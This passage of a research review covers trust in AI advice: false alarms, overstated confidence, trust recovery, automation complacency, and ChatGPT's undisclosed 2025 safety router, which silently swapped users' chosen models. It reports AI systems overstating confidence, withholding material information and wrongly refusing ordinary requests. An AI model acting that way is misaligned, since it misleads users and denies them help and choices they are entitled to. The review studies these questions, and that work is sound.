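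A user could have discovered the overstatement, but not quickly. The channel gave a same-day forecast of 20% on about 28% of days, so it would have taken around three months to see 25 of them. Someone who kept a record, as few people do, would probably have seen precipitation on at most one of those 25 days. If the true chance had been 20%, that would have happened only about 3% of the time. The right correction also varied by figure, so a user who learned to distrust "20%" and applied the same discount to "50%" would have made a good forecast worse. Bickel and Kim studied only the forecasts, not the people who used them, so their results can't show whether anyone learned to discount them.

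### How much do false alarms reduce compliance?

There is more evidence on how people respond to warnings of danger. Forecasters often warn too readily because they consider a missed disaster worse than a false alarm, and people may stop listening as a result. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, Washington, where an evacuation alarm has sounded repeatedly. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. But *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) cites field research on hurricanes in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again.

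In one of LeClerc's experiments, students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. A computer gave the advice that would save the most money in the long run, but almost 60% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms. On average, students stopped following its advice after only three nights.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested whether fewer false alarms would help. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it was worth salting when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The researchers varied the chance of freezing at which the computer recommended salting. Over 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing, someone who always followed its advice would have had these results:

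| Computer recommends salting at | Nights it recommends salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

Half of the participants who got advice also saw the probability of freezing. The next table shows how much the advice influenced people and how much their decisions cost. A compliance score of 1.00 means that participants' decisions matched the advice no more often than those of a control group who saw only a temperature forecast.

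| Computer recommends salting at | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.06 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.20 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 1.10 | 1.23 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 0.99 | 1.00 | $1,042 | $997 |

When the computer recommended salting at 10% instead of 20%, average compliance across the two formats fell from 1.16 to 1.05. Overcautious advice lost about two thirds of its influence. People may have had good reason to ignore some of it, because on 11 nights the computer recommended salting when the risk was too low to justify the cost. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate and concluded that false alarms may be a "subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather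 Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

Making the advice less cautious than it should have been didn't help either. Recommending salt at a 30% chance of freezing instead of 20% reduced false alarms, but it had no significant effect on compliance, trust or decision quality among people who saw only the advice. At 40%, the computer missed so many freezing nights that its advice had no influence. Since false alarms were common in every group, the experiment can't show how people would respond to a system that rarely gave false alarms.

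### Does giving the probability work better than a cautious warning?

Adding the probability helped more than changing how readily the computer gave a warning. When the computer advised salting at 20%, people who also saw the probability followed the advice more and made decisions that cost about $59 less per night. That closed 45% of the gap between the cost of decisions made with advice alone and the cost of the best possible decisions, $920 per night. Trust was also slightly higher among people who saw the probability (2.8 compared with 2.4 on a six-point scale), but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

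Showing people a probability can make them less likely to guard against a danger that is unlikely but serious. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile on nights when the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23%, but people who saw the probability salted less often than people who saw only the forecast temperature. A designer who wants people to take precautions against such dangers may therefore be tempted to give a firm warning without the number.

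*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) found that the best format for a forecast depends on what it is meant to get people to do. In each of 100 rounds, students either paid a fixed cost for protection or risked losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss varied by round but averaged 50%. For some students, protection cost 75 tokens, so taking the risk was usually best, and they could use a warning to decide when to pay. For others, it cost 25 tokens, so paying was usually best, and they could use a forecast to decide when it was safe not to. The table shows how often students made the choice that was best on average, with the 75-token group first.

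| What people saw | When their usual choice was best | When the other choice was best |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 77% / 70% | 22% / 28% |
| Recommendation only | 86% / 87% | 62% / 68% |
| Probability only | 81% / 78% | 88% / 94% |
| Both | 83% / 83% | 82% / 91% |

Recommendations worked slightly better than probabilities when they confirmed what people would have done anyway, but probabilities worked much better when people needed to do something unusual, which is when a warning matters most. Showing both gave most of the benefit of each.

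False alarms help to explain the difference. Bolton and Katok counted a forecast as a false alarm if the choice it supported turned out worse in that round. According to their statistical model, each false alarm reduced the odds that someone would later depart from their usual choice when they should. Among people at the same point in the game, the reduction was about 5% for forecasts with a probability and 9% for recommendations alone. False alarms didn't reduce compliance with forecasts that supported the usual choice. Bolton and Katok infer that people who lose faith in a forecast fall back on what they would do without one, which for most people who hear an evacuation alarm means staying at home.

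The researchers suggest that false alarms had a smaller effect when people were given probabilities because a probability shows that the forecast may be wrong. A round without a loss is no great surprise if the stated chance of a loss was 80%, but it looks like a mistake if people were simply told to pay. Explaining how the computer had calculated its recommendation didn't make up for leaving out the probability.

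Overstating confidence weakens this protection. If a system is right 60% of the time but displays 80%, users will expect two mistakes in every 10 answers when they should expect four. Cautious warnings have the same problem if they present a small risk as nearly certain.

### Trust over repeated sessions

In an experiment reported in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2023), people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. They trusted an accurate AI more than an inaccurate one, and their trust in the accurate AI rose as they worked through the cases.

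In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) then tested whether the timing of mistakes matters. They asked 208 people to evaluate 14 legal cases before and after seeing AI advice. Trust fell after both early and late mistakes but recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early mistakes, and it also recovered. In the betting game, by contrast, bets stayed low after five confident mistakes. The difference may be that Kahr and colleagues studied occasional errors by an AI that otherwise performed well. A single confident mistake did little harm in the betting game either.

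Trust can also recover over several days. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021), 201 people searched for housing in three sessions within a week. In each task, only one of 12 homes met all the requirements, and participants could look for it themselves or ask an AI. Trust changed slowly and depended heavily on the first session. But when the AI was inaccurate in the first session and consistently accurate afterwards, trust recovered and even improved.

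In both studies, trust recovered after the AI started giving good advice again. If an assistant permanently labels advice as 80% likely to be right when it is right 60% of the time, users never see that improvement, because four in 10 of those answers keep turning out wrong. Their trust could recover only if they forgave the mistakes or stopped noticing them.

Kahr's 2025 thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, concludes that people became more tolerant of an AI's errors as they grew familiar with it, and that this tolerance was not always appropriate. The thesis includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks and interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. The professionals came to trust the tool even though they knew it was imperfect, according to de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards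 Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. An AI's overstated confidence might therefore influence regular users for longer than the discounting model predicts, partly because they have become more tolerant of its mistakes.

Admitting uncertainty can increase trust among people who see the results for themselves. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. Some drivers saw a single estimate, while others also saw figures for a bad week and a good one. Seeing the range increased trust, although the researchers had expected it to reduce trust by drawing attention to the tool's errors. Cautious wording, which described what drivers earned "on average", made people more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low.

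## How do people judge being protected without being told?

People may object to a hidden adjustment even when it helps them, because they think nobody had the right to make it without asking. In September 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that OpenAI was sending some of their messages to a different model than the one they had picked. OpenAI did this to protect people in distress. Many of the users who complained said they weren't in distress and wanted the model they had chosen.

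### How ChatGPT began switching models

At the time, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5, but paying users could still pick older models such as GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warmth. Software called a router could already choose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model that works through a problem before answering.

In late August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those where the system detects signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests. The blogger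 Reece (2025) welcomed the plan and wished it had been in place earlier.

OpenAI had announced the policy before applying it, but it didn't notify people when the router sent one of their messages to a different model. On 27 September, a user posted evidence of this on X. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied the next day in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said that OpenAI had started testing a "safety routing system", which might switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such contexts. He added that each switch was temporary and applied to a single message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

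Turley said the system acted on "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. The heise article *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it wasn't clear how sensitive a topic had to be.

Users tried to work out for themselves when ChatGPT switched models. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges and the technical data ChatGPT sent to the browser, which showed which model wrote each reply. When Lex asked ChatGPT to "distil that last reply", the model Lex had selected answered, but when Lex first praised the reply and called ChatGPT "Nexus", a name Lex had given it, a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety" answered instead. Lex concluded that the router switched models in response to any emotional or personal message, including affection and questions about the model's own nature.

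The technical data are good evidence that the router switched models, but they don't show why. The two requests came at different points in the conversation, and the router may have taken earlier messages into account. Lex was also only one user, and had an unusual way of talking to ChatGPT. The table separates OpenAI's account from what users inferred.

| Question | What OpenAI said | What users inferred |
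|---|---|---|
| What triggers a switch? | Acute distress (2 September), then "sensitive and emotional topics" (28 September) | Almost any emotional or personal message, however harmless |
| Which model answers? | A reasoning model, or a GPT-5 model designed for these contexts | A stricter and often worse model |
| What is the purpose? | To handle these messages with extra care | To discourage attachment to the model, and to treat adults like children |
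| Can users tell? | Yes, if they ask | Not unless they already suspect it |

### What people complained about

Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many paying users were angry that they couldn't turn off the switching or easily see when it happened. One called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". Nield compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on and no children in the house.

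In an undated post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a user who felt a strong bond with GPT-4o accused the company of replacing it with GPT-5 while the screen still displayed the old name. The user would accept GPT-5 but wanted to know about the change and make the choice themselves. Another post, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, complained about replies labelled "GPT-5 used", so some switches were evidently visible afterwards, even if others were not.

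Users were still angry months later, when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its next model, GPT-5.1. The discussion drew more than 1,200 comments within hours, and The Decoder reported that most were sharply critical. Users said that complaints about work and fictional violence in games of *Dungeons & Dragons* had triggered the router. Some neurodivergent users said they relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and that the switches made it harder to use.

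These complaints can't show what most users thought. The Decoder pointed out that the forum attracts very engaged, technically skilled people, while most ChatGPT users never explore the model options. Someone who never picked a model has less reason to mind a switch. People who were glad to get a more careful reply, or who didn't notice one, also had little reason to post.

The complaints were also about different things. Some people missed GPT-4o, some disliked cautious answers from any model, and some objected mainly to the secrecy. Platformer reported that in OpenAI's question sessions, users seemed most upset when ChatGPT wrongly refused to help them. Showing a notice at each switch would have addressed the secrecy, but it wouldn't have helped people who wanted GPT-4o back.

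### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI continued to switch models for sensitive messages but changed which model received them. According to its *Model Release Notes*, on 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast chat model, to respond better to people in distress. The router would now send sensitive messages to that model if the person had selected another non-reasoning model or left the choice to ChatGPT. OpenAI said the updated model handled such messages as well as the slower reasoning model did. People would still have to ask which model was active.

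In December, OpenAI removed the router for people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go. This also ended the forwarding of messages that showed distress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. OpenAI argued that these users no longer needed a switch because the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, did better on safety tests. It also said they preferred the standard chat experience. A source familiar with the decision said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to reply. Reasoning models also cost OpenAI more to run.

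OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so users who preferred it could no longer be switched away from it. In September 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for Plus and Pro subscribers, but its *ChatGPT release notes* added that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". A year after the discovery, paying users could still get a reply from a model they hadn't selected.

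Other protections came to rely less on switching. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about warning signs in a person's earlier conversations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them when a later conversation raises a serious concern. For example, it may refuse details it would give someone else who asked the same question. OpenAI published the policy but didn't mention notifying the people the summaries describe.

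OpenAI has been more open about some other limits. In October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, even when the detail was available elsewhere online. The limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (OpenAI, quoted in Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The rule is paternalistic towards some users and protects other people from violence, but it doesn't depend on a hidden judgement about the person asking.

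It also gave adults a way to challenge one kind of judgement. Since January 2026, ChatGPT has estimated from people's behaviour whether they are under 18, and it applies stricter rules to those it classifies as minors. Adults wrongly placed in the teenagers' version can prove their age with a selfie, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. Adults whom the router wrongly classified as in distress had no similar way to correct the mistake.

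### Did the switching help people in distress?

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which compared replies from the updated GPT-5 with those from earlier models. The company worked with more than 170 clinicians and defined which replies were undesirable, such as those that affirm a delusion. Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations.

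| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies, real use | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | Acceptable replies in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The clinicians' ratings are the most relevant to the switching, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which many of the angry users had selected. The other columns compare the new model with the August version of GPT-5. If the ratings are right, moving a message about suicide from GPT-4o to the new model made an undesirable reply about half as likely, at least in difficult conversations like those in the test.

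These figures all describe replies, not what happened to the people who received them. None compares people whose messages the router moved with similar people whose messages it left alone. A better reply may lead someone to call a friend or a helpline, but an abrupt change of tone from a model they trusted could also make them end the conversation. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so there is doubt about what the best reply would have been.

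These conversations are rare, which helps explain why so many harmless messages triggered a switch. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. It acknowledged that a system must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of such messages. The table uses invented false-alarm rates to show what a detector that catches 90% of them would flag in a million messages.

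| Messages that matter | Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

In the first row, the detector makes 22 false alarms for every message it correctly flags. Switching is still worthwhile if the average benefit to a person in danger is more than 22 times the average harm to someone who isn't. That seems likely if the only harm is one stiff reply, but the harm is greater if people stop confiding in ChatGPT or conclude that the company is deceiving them. OpenAI hasn't published the router's actual rate of false alarms, and we can't estimate it from users' examples, because people don't post about the harmless messages that went through as normal.

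The evidence on the later safety summaries has the same gap. In OpenAI's tests of risks that emerged across several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe replies by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, and people can't correct a summary they don't know about.

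### Why a well-meant lie can make people angry

Experiments on lies between people can separate secrecy from the other grievances. *Paternalistic Lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of well-meant lie. Some lies bring a benefit that nobody would dispute, such as a lie that wins the other person more money at no cost to them. A paternalistic lie requires the liar to guess what is best for the other person. In one set-up, a lie determined whether someone got the chance of a smaller prize soon or a larger one later. Many people would wait for the larger prize, but some would rather have the money sooner, and the liar doesn't know which the other person prefers.

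In seven studies with 2,260 participants, Lupoli and colleagues found that people appreciated lies that brought an undisputed benefit but judged paternalistic liars harshly. They did so because they doubted that the liar meant well, felt that the lie violated their autonomy, and thought that the liar had misjudged what they wanted. Liars could repair some of the damage by explaining their good intentions.

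The complaints about ChatGPT match all three reasons. Users suspected OpenAI's motives, demanded to choose for themselves, and said the router had mistaken ordinary feelings for a crisis. Turley's explanation may have helped with the first, but he offered users no choice and no way to correct a mistake. The comparison is imperfect because an unannounced switch isn't necessarily a lie. It comes closest to one if the screen names a model that didn't write the reply, as the user attached to GPT-4o alleged.

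Other experiments have found that lying can increase trust. In *Prosocial Lies*, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) had people play games for money in which a partner could lie to benefit them. People then passed more money to a partner who had told such a lie than to one who had been honest but selfish. When the experiments separated intentions from lying, people cared far more about whether their partner had tried to help them than whether the partner had told the truth.

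But this was trust in the partner's kindness. In Levine and Schweitzer's last study, people played a game in which they could rely on what a partner told them or pay to check it. They trusted partners less if those partners had a history of well-meant lies. People seem to have sensibly concluded that someone who lies out of kindness is kind but not always truthful. For an AI adviser, trust in its truthfulness matters more than trust in its kindness, because people mostly use one to find out what is true.

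The two papers agree more than they seem to. The lies that increased trust had benefits that were easy to see, and in some of the games the liar gave up money to tell them. When ChatGPT moves someone's message to another model, that person can't see whether they benefited, because they don't know what the original model would have replied. They also can't tell whether the switch cost OpenAI money or saved it.

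People also accept some kinds of undisclosed influence more readily than others. *Do Europeans Like Nudges?* (Reisch and Sunstein, 2016) surveyed six countries and found majority support for most of the nudges it described, such as calorie labels. Subliminal messages in cinemas against smoking and overeating were much less popular, although their aims were as good. *American Attitudes Toward Nudges* (Jung and Mellers, 2016) found that Americans preferred reminders and education to defaults, which they saw as a greater threat to autonomy. People with a strong desire for control were especially likely to oppose defaults. If users who choose their own model also have a strong desire for control, they are the most likely to resent losing that choice.

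These surveys covered people's views of policies in general. Someone may approve of a protection for the public and still resent it when a system applies it to them by mistake. A survey of ChatGPT's users could therefore have shown majority support for the switching as well as anger among those it affected.

### When the deceiver is a machine

Observers can be quite tolerant of a robot lying to someone for that person's good. In *Human Perceptions of Social Robot Deception Behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) gave 498 people one of three stories about a robot. In the first, a robot caring for a woman with Alzheimer's disease told her that her dead husband would be home later. In the second, a cleaning robot secretly filmed a visitor, and in the third, a shop robot falsely claimed to feel pain. People disapproved most of the secret filming and least of the lie to the woman, which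 many said was justified because it spared her distress.

The participants were judging a lie told to someone else, who couldn't have coped with the truth. Lupoli and colleagues studied people who had themselves been lied to and were able to decide for themselves. Most adults who vented to ChatGPT about work would say they were able to decide too, but the router had to treat them as people who might not cope with the truth.

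People also value a reply differently depending on who they think wrote it. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 people read replies written by AI. Some were told that a human had written them and others that an AI had. People found the same words more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. They also valued a human's reply less if they suspected that the person had used AI to write it. The swap in ChatGPT was between two AI models, so the effect may have been weaker. Still, the result makes it plausible that people who felt close to GPT-4o would dislike another model's reply even if a clinician rated it better.

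### Is undisclosed protection justified?

The case for protecting people without telling them is strongest in emergencies. Someone in a psychotic episode may be unable to judge which model would serve them best, and a request for permission would come at the worst moment. A notice that ChatGPT has detected signs of distress could embarrass them or strengthen a belief that somebody is watching them. It could also teach people who want harmful details how to rephrase their questions. Everyone else loses little if the careful model's reply is nearly as good.

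This argument supports hiding the switch from a few people at particular moments. It doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't tell everyone clearly in advance, inside the product, what would trigger a switch, or why adults couldn't choose, while calm, what should happen in a crisis. OpenAI planned a feature that would let adults consent to protection before they need it. It described this "trusted contact" feature as letting them name someone to be notified when they may need support.

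The objection from autonomy is that competent adults are entitled to make their own decisions, even bad ones, about emotional matters. OpenAI had described its aim as "guiding—not deciding" when people face personal challenges. By that standard, it could have suggested a more careful model and let the person refuse it. Swaminathan and Danks's condition of reasonable consent in advance is less demanding. Many people would probably agree to be switched during a suicidal crisis, but far fewer would agree to it because they had thanked ChatGPT warmly.

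A protector can also be wrong about what is good for someone. The router could misclassify fiction or affection as danger, and even when it correctly detected distress, the person might have benefited more from the familiar model. People who know about the switch can point out the mistake or go elsewhere for help, but those who don't may notice only that ChatGPT has become colder and blame themselves.

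Secrecy also makes it hard to hold a company to account. Users learned how the router behaved by inspecting technical data, but couldn't establish what triggered it. Outsiders couldn't check whether it served users or the company, whose interests include lower costs, more daily users and protection from lawsuits. OpenAI could answer this objection by publishing the triggers, the rate of false alarms and the results for the people affected, without putting a notice beside every message.

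Telling people they were being protected would probably have done little harm in this case, because a careful reply, unlike an overstated confidence figure, doesn't rely on a false belief to work. The exceptions are people who would reject the reply because of its source and people who would use what they were told to get around the protection.

### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for how their models should behave. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, a model should by default neither state falsehoods nor deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. A user can waive this rule, for instance to play a game, but a developer's general instruction to be friendly doesn't waive it. The Model Spec also rules out white lies that amount to flattery or work against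 the user's interests.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is stricter about white lies. Claude should not tell them at all, or create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. It may still choose what to emphasise and phrase bad news with compassion. The constitution describes this as being "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". The rule covers only sincere assertions, so fiction and role-play don't count as lies.

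| Behaviour | OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | Anthropic's constitution (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a white lie | Forbidden if it flatters or harms the user's interests | Forbidden in sincere conversation |
| Leaving something out | Allowed for good reason, but not to mislead | Allowed for good reason, but not to mislead |
| Declining to help | Allowed, and the model should be open about it | Allowed without giving reasons, but Claude must not hide that it is declining |
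| Giving a deliberately weaker answer while presenting it as full help | Conflicts with the rule against misleading users | Expressly forbidden as dishonest |

Both documents therefore allow a model to protect someone by openly refusing to give dangerous details or by putting the most helpful facts first, but not by inventing reassuring facts. The painting assistant's overstated confidence would break both sets of rules unless the user had agreed to it.

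Under the constitution, Claude should care about people's long-term wellbeing while respecting their right to make their own decisions. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. It should also avoid lecturing people who haven't asked for moral advice. One test in the constitution applies directly to hidden adjustments. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

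In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec on supporting people's ties to the real world. It discourages language that could lead to isolation or emotional reliance on the AI. Users and developers can't override the section because it has the highest level of authority, which OpenAI calls "root". An adult can ask ChatGPT to pretend, but not to encourage dependence. OpenAI's principles for teenagers put safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, though they also include a commitment to transparency.

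These rules were written for models, not routers. Turley said the switching was meant to give answers that followed the Model Spec, but each answer could do so without the user knowing which model wrote it. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude decline to reveal which model a product uses, as long as it doesn't deny being Claude. ChatGPT names the active model when asked, which would satisfy a rule against lying about it. But this may not satisfy the Model Spec's rule against withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, as knowing about the switch probably would for someone who had deliberately chosen GPT-4o.

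## Does filtering make people check less?

A filter that hides false alarms makes people take the remaining alerts more seriously, but it may also lead them to stop looking for what the system missed. The best evidence on these two effects comes from separate experiments, so estimating the net effect requires combining their results.

### How complacency develops

People have a sensible reason to check a reliable system less, because each check takes time and almost always confirms that the system was right. If they have other work, they turn to it, and they keep doing so because nothing goes wrong. As a result, they aren't checking when the system eventually makes a mistake. Checking less is complacency only if people check less than the system's error rate warrants.

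Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. Forty people worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed either low or high for some people, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied.

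The experiment compared constant with changing reliability, so it doesn't show that people become complacent only with very reliable systems. Unpredictability seems to have kept people alert. Having other tasks also mattered, because people caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task.

A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. The review also found that complacency overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice without properly weighing other information. Automation bias causes errors of omission, when people miss something because the system didn't mention it, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice. The review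 concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied errors of commission. They trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, then gave 42 of them a computer aid that diagnosed faults. They warned these students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis. The aid got 18 faults right before it misdiagnosed one, and 18 of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without the aid, one got the same fault wrong.

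Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to spot the mistake. But the students who followed it spent less time on each reading than those who caught the mistake. Manzey and his co-authors call this "looking but not seeing". Making users click through the evidence before they accept an alert may therefore not prevent complacency.

In a second experiment, half of the 88 students saw the aid make a mistake at the start. When it made another at the end, 2 of those 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. Among students who used the aid for two hours, those who had seen the early mistake also made more of the necessary checks while the aid was working properly (97% compared with 92%). Their trust in the aid took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they went on checking just as carefully.

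The experiment doesn't support the idea that each success makes people a little more complacent. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. The groups are too small for that difference to mean much, but it is in the opposite direction. Students seem to have relied on the aid from the start and become careful only once they saw it fail. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that these effects normally develop over months and years, and that a laboratory study can only imitate this in a few hours.

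### What a filter hides

All the students in the second experiment got the same warning that the aid could be wrong, so seeing it fail must have had an effect that the warning alone didn't. A filter gives users less of that experience. If it works well, they see few mistakes and may conclude that the system makes few.

However, false alarms and missed cases give people different information. A false alarm is a reason to doubt the next alert, but little reason to check cases without an alert, since a system that warns too readily should miss fewer real dangers. Hiding false alarms would therefore make people check those cases less mainly if they treat any mistake as a sign that the whole system is unreliable, which they may well do. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, an AI's confident mistakes in one subject made people bet less on its answers in another.

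In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 cases are serious. The unfiltered system flags 18 of them, along with 180 harmless cases. The filtered system flags 16 of them, along with 24 harmless cases. Users act on half of the unfiltered alerts and 90% of the filtered ones. If they also check the cases without alerts, they find half of the serious ones that the system missed.

| | Unfiltered | Filtered |
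|---|---|---|
| Serious cases flagged | 18 | 16 |
| False alarms | 180 | 24 |
| Share of alerts that are serious | 9% | 40% |
| Serious cases caught by acting on alerts | 9 | 14.4 |
| Serious cases found by checking the rest | 1 | 2 |
| Total caught | 10 | 16.4 |
| Total if the filter makes users stop checking | – | 14.4 |

Filtering does better with or without complacency, but complacency removes 2 of the 6.4 extra cases. Filtering also saves work, because users act on about 22 false alarms instead of 90.

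Complacency matters more as the filter gets stricter. Suppose the filter flags F of the 20 serious cases and users still act on 90% of its alerts. If they keep checking the rest, they catch

0.9F + 0.5(20 − F) = 10 + 0.4F

Users who keep checking catch more serious cases than the 10 they would catch without the filter, however few it flags, because checking finds some of the cases the filter hides. If they stop checking, they catch only 0.9F, where F is the number of serious cases the filter flags. This is less than 10 once F falls to 11. A designer who assumes that users will keep checking could therefore make the filter too strict without realising it.

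Filtering also helps careful users less. Someone who acts on 80% of the unfiltered alerts already catches 15.4 serious cases, including the one they find by checking. The filter would raise that to 16.4 if they kept checking but lower it to 14.4 if they stopped.

The example assumes that people dismiss serious alerts as often as false ones. Skilled users can often tell them apart, and when they can, excess alerts harm them less and a filter helps them less. Clinicians override more than 90% of some medication alerts, but many of those overrides are correct, so the override rate doesn't measure how many real dangers they miss.

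Stopping the checks may also be reasonable. With the filter, users have to check 480 cases without alerts to find one serious case. If each check takes a minute, that is eight hours' work, which may be worthwhile for a missed cancer but not for a minor billing error. Without the filter, they would have to check 802 cases, so filtering makes each check more valuable, even though it gives users the impression that there is less to find. Users who stop checking no longer find the serious cases the system misses, so they can't discover that they were wrong to stop.

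### Do people put in less effort when the AI is confident?

Agarwal and colleagues measured effort in their fact-checking experiment by timing people and recording whether they looked things up. People spent about 40% less time on statements that GPT-4o rated as certainly true than on those it rated as 50% likely to be true. Some of the difference may come from the statements themselves, because people found the ones with confident ratings slightly easier.

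A better comparison is between statements shown with GPT-4o's prediction and statements shown without it. The researchers chose at random which statements came with a prediction, so difficulty can't explain the difference.

| | Without the AI's prediction | With the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Said they used an outside source | 69% | 63% |
| Clicked the search link | 42% | 37% |
| Time per statement | 48 seconds | 45 seconds |
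| Accuracy | 68.9% | 72.3% |

Effort fell by 8% to 11%, depending on the measure, but accuracy rose. The researchers estimate that working less made people's own information only a little less precise, while the prediction gave them useful information to add. The researchers therefore found no advantage in hiding GPT-4o's confidence to make people work harder.

The policy that let GPT-4o decide the statements it was confident about worked much like a filter, since people saw only the rest. The average time people spent per statement fell from 45 seconds to 20, counting the statements nobody looked at, and accuracy rose to 74.9%.

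This is the best experimental evidence here in favour of letting people check less, but the conditions were favourable. GPT-4o's confidence was calibrated, so it was a good guide to which statements people could safely leave unchecked. Participants also learned the correct answer after each statement they judged, which regularly reminded them that GPT-4o could be wrong. Users of a hospital alert filter may have neither calibrated confidence to rely on nor regular feedback.

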